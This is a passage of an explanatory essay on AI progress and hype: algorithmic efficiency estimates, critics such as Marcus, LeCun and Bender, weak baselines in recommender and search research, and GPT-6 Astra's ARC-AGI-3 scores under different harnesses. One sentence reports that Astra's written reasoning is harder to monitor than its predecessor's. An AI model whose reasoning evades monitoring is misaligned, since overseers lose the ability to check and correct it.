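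Solvers differed greatly in how much they gained from better hardware. Grasp solved only three more puzzles on hardware 20 years newer. MapleSat solved the most puzzles on the new computer but the fewest of the new solvers on the old one, perhaps because its makers had tuned it for modern machines. Fichte and colleagues warn that other puzzles or solvers could give a different result. They also chose a set of puzzles that was not hopeless for old solvers or old hardware. Adding puzzles that only a new solver on a new computer could solve would have made the joint share even larger.

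### What efficiency means for a language model

Researchers measure improvements in language model training by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less computing power a new method needs to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 100 units of computing power to reach a certain error in predicting text and the new one needs 10, the gain is a factor of 10. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, estimated that these gains multiplied to a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

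Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this factor to specific inventions. They took a small modern transformer, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most of these changes raised the computing power needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains, including the one from the transformer itself, came to 21.7, but the measured total was only 7.9. Even with generous allowances for improvements they had not tested, such as better training data, the total stayed below 100.

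They found most of the missing gain by looking at size. Before the transformer, the usual network for text was the LSTM, which reads a passage one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. To reach a fairly high error, which takes little computing power, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as a modern transformer. To reach a lower error it needed 29 times as much. They extended the trend to the much larger budgets of 2023 and got these figures:

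| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 times |
| A better balance between the size of the network and the amount of text | 3.7 times |
| Other changes, worth about the same at any size | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The better balance between network size and training text comes from research published in 2022. Developers had followed an earlier rule and built networks too large for the amount of text they were trained on, a mistake that became more wasteful as budgets grew. Correcting it and adopting the transformer together account for 88 per cent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold gain counts as half of a hundredfold gain.

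The same ideas help little on a small model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a very small computing budget, ten years of better methods brought a gain of perhaps 20 times, less than the 32 times that chips would gain by doubling in power every two years. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* claims that language models have gained more reliably from scale than from clever architecture. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, that contrast is misleading, because a clever architecture is a large part of why scale helped so much.

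Their findings also imply that measured progress in methods depends on which older model is used for comparison. Suppose a developer invents nothing for five years and only trains larger transformers. Its methods would appear to improve every year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with size, but would show no improvement when compared with last year's transformer.

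The figure of 3,360 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, fewer than GraphCast. Few researchers have studied how best to train large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked.

### A second method, and a wide range

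Ho and colleagues estimated efficiency from the abilities of finished models, as measured by their benchmark scores. They assumed that

ability = k × ln(computing power) + b

where ln is the natural logarithm, k is how much ability extra computing power buys, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, because the makers trained those with the same methods and data. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To reach the same ability a year later, a developer could therefore lower ln(computing power) by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, which means using e^1.77, or about 6, times less computing power.

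The answer depends heavily on which model family is used. LLaMA 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, and with the margins of error the range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. When k is low, extra computing power adds little ability, so the formula attributes more of the progress to better methods. The formula also assumes that a new method gives the same factor of improvement at every size, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be wrong for the transformer. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the factor may vary with size but did not have enough data to test this in detail.

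Gundlach and colleagues' total works out to a factor of about 2.1 a year. The two estimates cover different years and kinds of performance, so they don't contradict each other, but neither is reliable as a precise rate.

### Multiplying efficiency by spending

The gains from better methods and bigger budgets multiply each other. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 each year. Part of that growth came from better chips and the rest from more spending. If chips delivered 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar each year, for instance, developers would have had to spend about 2.9 times as much each year as the year before.

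Suppose that the computing power used for training grows 4.1-fold a year and methods become 2.1 times as efficient each year. After one year, a new model is as good as one trained by last year's methods with 4.1 × 2.1, or 8.6, times the computing power. After three years the factor is 8.6³, or roughly 640, of which computing power supplies a factor of 69 and better methods a factor of 9. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the gain comes from computing power. If Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 6 replaces 2.1, computing power's share falls to 44 per cent, so it is uncertain which contributed more.

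This calculation treats the two factors as independent, which they probably are not. If budgets stopped growing, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop growing too, and the measured 2.1 would shrink. More computing power would not have been enough without better methods, either. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer who trained an LSTM with a 2023 computing budget would have done no better than one who used the newer methods with 1/3,360 of that budget. Budgets grew 4.1-fold a year, so they had been that small nearly six years earlier.

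## Why some observers call AI capability claims hype

A critic who calls a claim about AI "hype" may mean that the system can't do what its makers claim. Some critics accept the result and object only to the makers describing it in human terms. Others think the system's abilities will change the world much more slowly than the makers predict, and many point out that the makers profit when people believe them. These charges need different evidence. A proof that passes every check in Lean shows that a model can do some mathematics, but it doesn't show how soon the model will affect most people's jobs.

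### Doubts about the ability itself

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks perform badly in situations unlike those in their training data. He was less dismissive than usual in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), posted the day OpenAI announced the model. He thought it looked like a genuine advance and was pleased that the model wrote compact symbolic descriptions of the puzzles it solved, an approach he had campaigned for. But he did not know how robust this ability was. He expected "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks, and the best results where someone can verify the answer.

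At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, advised anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models. He thinks that learning to predict text doesn't give a system a good enough model of the physical world. He has since left Meta to found a company that tries to build such models in another way.

The best reply to a flat denial of AI's capabilities is a result that outsiders have checked, such as Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That proof doesn't answer Marcus's narrower doubt, because few tasks are easier to verify than a proof in Lean. His doubt also fits OpenAI's own figures, in which agents completed fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. LeCun is predicting the limits of a method, and no current score can refute that prediction. His critics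 can only point out how often language models have passed limits that people predicted for them, including one that he predicted.

### Human words for what machines do

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, in their book *The AI Con* (2025), call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and treat "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term. They worry that people who are told a program "understands" will trust it with work it can't do. The ELIZA effect suggests this worry is reasonable.

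The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He wrote that programmers would name a procedure UNDERSTAND and then assume that it understood something. He suggested that they call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood.

McDermott's test also works on current claims. A "reasoning model" becomes a model that produces a long text before its answer, and its benchmark scores stay the same. "The model understood the game" becomes the more modest "the model finished most levels in fewer moves than a typical person", which a test can support.

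Dismissive terms can mislead too. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude works through a sum in steps before it answers, which someone who thinks of it as a "text extruder" would not expect. Bender and Hanna are right that describing a model in human terms requires more evidence than a good test score. Experiments on a model's internal activity can sometimes provide that evidence, at least for modest terms such as "intermediate result".

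### How soon it will matter

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI is important but expect it to spread slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that they renamed their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, after the success of their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The newsletter had mostly covered AI's present and near-term effects. According to Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the essay's thesis is that AI is another general-purpose technology, like electricity, the car and the internet.

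*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a talk by Narayanan, divides the route from an invention to its effects into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as language models. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI. A few early adopters use the products, for instance to make simple apps. Eventually, people and organisations change how they work. A benchmark tests only the first stage, and Narayanan sees a big gap between models and useful products. The productivity studies of programmers, in which people wrote far more code but released only somewhat more software, fit his account.

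*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that benchmarks can fail to measure usefulness, that models can be capable but unreliable, and that adoption is slow where safety matters. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI could change human life. This disagreement is mainly about the final effect, which could be very large even if adoption is slow.

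A stronger objection is that some effects don't depend on hospitals or law firms reorganising. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. AI companies can use their own models to build better ones, and METR's investigation at Anthropic suggests that this has begun. But outsiders can't properly check that conclusion, and the evidence from ordinary businesses still favours Narayanan and Kapoor.

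### Who profits from the claim

Marcus also complained that enthusiasts had early access to GPT-6 Astra and sceptics did not, which he called "a sound marketing strategy". OpenAI's published figures drew complaints too. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. One was Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, which OpenAI first gave as 4.2 per cent, then 2 per cent, then 4.2 per cent again.

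Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, called the practice "benchmaxxing", which means re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, saying that scores often change in the last hours before a launch because the model version, its surrounding software and the grading are still changing. Some of OpenAI's edits also raised a competitor's scores. Chen wants companies to state what changed whenever they revise a figure.

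A financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes results that don't help sell the model. It reports that Astra scored 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0 per cent, and that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Sceptics have financial interests too. LeCun's company needs investors who doubt that language models are enough, and Marcus, Bender and Hanna all sell books.

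### Promises that failed

Suspicion of AI claims has a long history. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and its makers had chosen sentences that fit these limits. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machines might translate important kinds of text within five years, perhaps three. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the American agencies that funded this research, found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, and twice as expensive. Most of the funding then ended.

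Rosenblatt's perceptron had a similar start. In July 1958 he and the US Navy demonstrated it to the press in a simulation on a large computer. After 50 attempts, it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's science funding body. He found that no part of the field had achieved the major impact its researchers had promised. He gave a technical reason, the "combinatorial explosion", in which a search that works on a small problem fails on a large one because the possibilities multiply at every step. The Logic Theorist had faced the same difficulty. Britain then sharply cut its support for AI research.

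In all three cases, people had seen a small demonstration and assumed that more work would achieve the rest. The aims were not absurd, since computers now translate ordinary documents well, though half a century later than Dostert hoped, and successors of the perceptron can recognize images and produce speech and text.

A more recent forecast failed for a different reason. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. By 2025, *The New York Times* reported, the Mayo Clinic in the United States employed more than 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Programs did become good at finding particular abnormalities in scans, but Hinton had treated this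 part of the job as the whole job, when radiologists also choose which scan to do, carry out procedures and advise other doctors. IBM made a similar mistake when it moved Watson from a quiz show to cancer treatment.

### Progress that vanished under a fair comparison

Researchers can also mislead one another. They usually compare a new method with an older one, called the baseline. If the baseline is weak, even a mediocre method looks like progress.

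Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, show how this happens. One old method, known as ItemKNN, recommends things similar to what a person has already chosen. It calculates the similarity of two items, A and B, like this:

similarity = number who chose both / (√(number who chose A) × √(number who chose B) + h)

Suppose that 100 people chose each of two popular films and 50 chose both. With h set to 0, the films' similarity is 50/100, or 0.50. If just one person chose two obscure films and nobody else chose either, the similarity of those films is 1/1, the maximum, even though the overlap may be a coincidence. With h set to 10, the popular pair gets 50/110, or 0.45, and the obscure pair gets 1/11, or 0.09. Finding a good value for h takes a little work, and a researcher who wants a new method to win has no incentive to do it.

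Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 papers from leading conferences that proposed deep learning methods for recommending items to users. They could reproduce the results of only seven. Six of those seven methods did not consistently beat simple methods that the researchers had tuned. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

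One of the six was Collaborative Memory Networks. Its paper compared it with a version of ItemKNN that left out h, and did not explain how the baselines were tuned. Once the simple methods were tuned, at least one of them beat the network on each of three data sets. The gap was under two percentage points on two of these, but on the third, the best method was to recommend the most popular items to everybody. This put an item the person had chosen among the first five suggestions 54 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for the network.

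Weak baselines also spread from one paper to the next. For example, an old method might score 50 without tuning and 60 with it. The first neural network scores 53 and beats the untuned version. The next two score 55 and 57, and researchers compare each only with the network before it. All three papers report progress, but the best network still scores lower than the old method would after an afternoon of tuning.

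The problem has persisted. A larger study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 neural ones. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) tested five newer networks, and at least one traditional method beat each of them. In one data set, 17,290 of 23,566 users had some of the same data in both the training and test sets. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, argue that the field still has many of the failings a colleague described in 2011. These studies cover academic methods on public data, so they don't show whether the networks big companies train on their own customers' data are better than old methods.

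### Search engines, and a critic who changed his mind

Jimmy Lin, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, made the same accusation about search in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018). To test it, he and his colleagues collected 109 papers that had used the same set of news articles and queries from a 2004 search competition (Yang, Lu and colleagues, *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, 2019).

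The papers measured success by average precision, which is higher when a search engine puts relevant documents nearer the top. If a query has two relevant documents and the engine ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first position and 2/4 at the fourth, and the average is 0.75. Yang and colleagues found no obvious upward trend in the scores between 2005 and 2018. The best score, 0.369, came from 2009 and used no neural network. A third of the papers used a baseline worse than the median entry in the original competition.

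Yang and colleagues also tested whether improvements add up. One neural model, DRMM, had raised the score from 0.255 to 0.279 in the paper that introduced it. They started from a stronger baseline that searches once, adds words from the top results to the query and searches again. This scored 0.303 without any neural network. Adding DRMM raised it to 0.315, about half the original gain. Two improvements can overlap like this when they find the same missing documents. The other four neural models in the study brought no significant gain.

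But a year later, Lin withdrew his general criticism, which he called his "heretical beliefs", in *The neural hype, justified!* (December 2019). During that year, researchers had begun to rank search results with BERT, a Google language model trained on a large amount of ordinary text. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey Lin co-wrote, reports that models based on BERT did substantially better than earlier neural models in a large 2019 evaluation, and that this held across different teams.

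Earlier neural models had to learn much of what they needed from a few hundred queries with marked results. That may be too few to learn that a search for "tragic love story" should find a text about "star-crossed lovers", since the two phrases share no words. BERT had learned a great deal about how words relate before it was trained on any queries. Lin was right about the papers he criticised, but they were a poor guide to how well neural networks would perform a year later.

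Weak comparisons have also appeared in research on language models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested small models whose makers claimed that reinforcement learning had improved their mathematics. A popular test has only 30 questions, so each correct answer adds over three percentage points. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone gives its score a standard deviation of about eight points. Averaging ten runs, the paper's recommended minimum, reduces this to less than three.

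One study found that the gains claimed for a group of small models were no larger than the differences between repeated runs of their starting model. Gains from training on worked examples held up better. The study did not test the largest models, and random variation of this size can't explain a rise of 50 points.

### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores on one day

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7 and 99.9 per cent on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. Humans can solve every game, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that makes the benchmark.

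The foundation ran both tests itself. The tests differed in the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it selects from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It preserves Astra's private reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

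| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. The best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The foundation's results don't show how much each memory feature contributed.

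OpenAI had already complained about the old set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At the time, the official harness discarded a model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. Changing both settings raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the same scale, because most people need more actions than the scoring standard allows.

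François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considered general settings fair if any customer can use them, but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. By this standard, 99.9 per cent is a legitimate score.

The comparison that OpenAI published in September was less fair. OpenAI claimed that Astra "saturates" the benchmark and listed its 99.9 per cent next to 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, disclosing only in a footnote that Astra's harness had changed two settings. GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. TNW, which had repeated the comparison in its own coverage, later pointed out that the like-for-like improvement was still enormous. It also reported that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2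 per cent to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia, so part of the gap between Astra and its competitors may come from the software around them.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested much more than either score shows. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do or learn nearly anything a person can. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes his suggestion that people would one day date its creation to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of real life. OpenAI's own definition of AGI is based on most economically valuable work, but EconoTimes (2026) notes that the company reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of professional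 tasks.

The ability is there even in the less favourable set-up. The critics have a better case against the comparison in OpenAI's table, and a much better one against Brockman's description, which relies on a word the test was not designed to justify.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Sceptics have been badly wrong as well. In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later, in March 2016.

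In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said he thought a language model, however powerful, would never learn from text alone that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. Within about a year, OpenAI's models could answer that question. This counts against his example of what text cannot teach, but it doesn't refute his wider view that such models understand the physical world poorly.

Groups of forecasters did little better at predicting AI progress. In 2021 professional forecasters predicted that the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, would reach about 13 per cent by the middle of 2022, but it reached 50 per cent. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people with strong forecasting records how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They put the chance at 2.3 per cent on average, and specialists in the subject put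 it at 8.6 per cent. Two companies' models reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. Even ARC Prize expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people in its games, but Astra used fewer than the typical successful human player on 96 per cent of levels.

Enthusiasts' predictions have been just as far off. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who helped create the Logic Theorist, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. No computer beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997. A hand-designed program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, though mathematicians may disagree about how important that result was.

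People also tend to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue could only play chess, and Hofstadter concluded that chess needed less thought than he had believed. His conclusion was reasonable, but if people draw the same one about every task a machine learns, no result could ever count in AI's favour.

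Observers can avoid moving the goalposts by stating their standard in advance. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so nobody can accuse it of changing its standard for Astra. Marcus also committed to a standard in late 2024, when he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI could do ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of them. One task is to turn ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check, with little or no human help, and Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem comes at least close to that.

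### How to check a claim

A reader doesn't need to know how a system works to test a claim about it. These questions catch most of the errors above:

1. **How did the best older method do?** Somebody should have tuned it as carefully as the new one. A comparison with only last year's neural network is not enough.
2. **Did both systems have the same help?** Memory, tools, time and number of attempts can matter as much as the model. If they differ, the claim is about the whole set-up.
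3. **Would the gain survive a second run?** On a test of 30 questions, a lead of three points is one answer.
4. **Is the test itself sound?** The answers may have been in the training data, or the scoring may reject correct work, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified found.
5. **Who chose the examples?** The Georgetown team picked its own sentences. A demonstration is more convincing if it comes with a failure rate, or if outsiders supplied the problems.
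6. **Has anyone without a stake repeated it?** If the evidence is secret, the claim deserves less confidence, even if the developer has a good reason for the secrecy.
7. **Does the conclusion describe the task in the test?** "Finds tumours in chest scans" may be true when "replaces radiologists" is false.
8. **Could the forecast turn out wrong?** It needs a date and a result that both sides would accept. Dostert gave five years, so by 1959 anyone could see that he had been mistaken.
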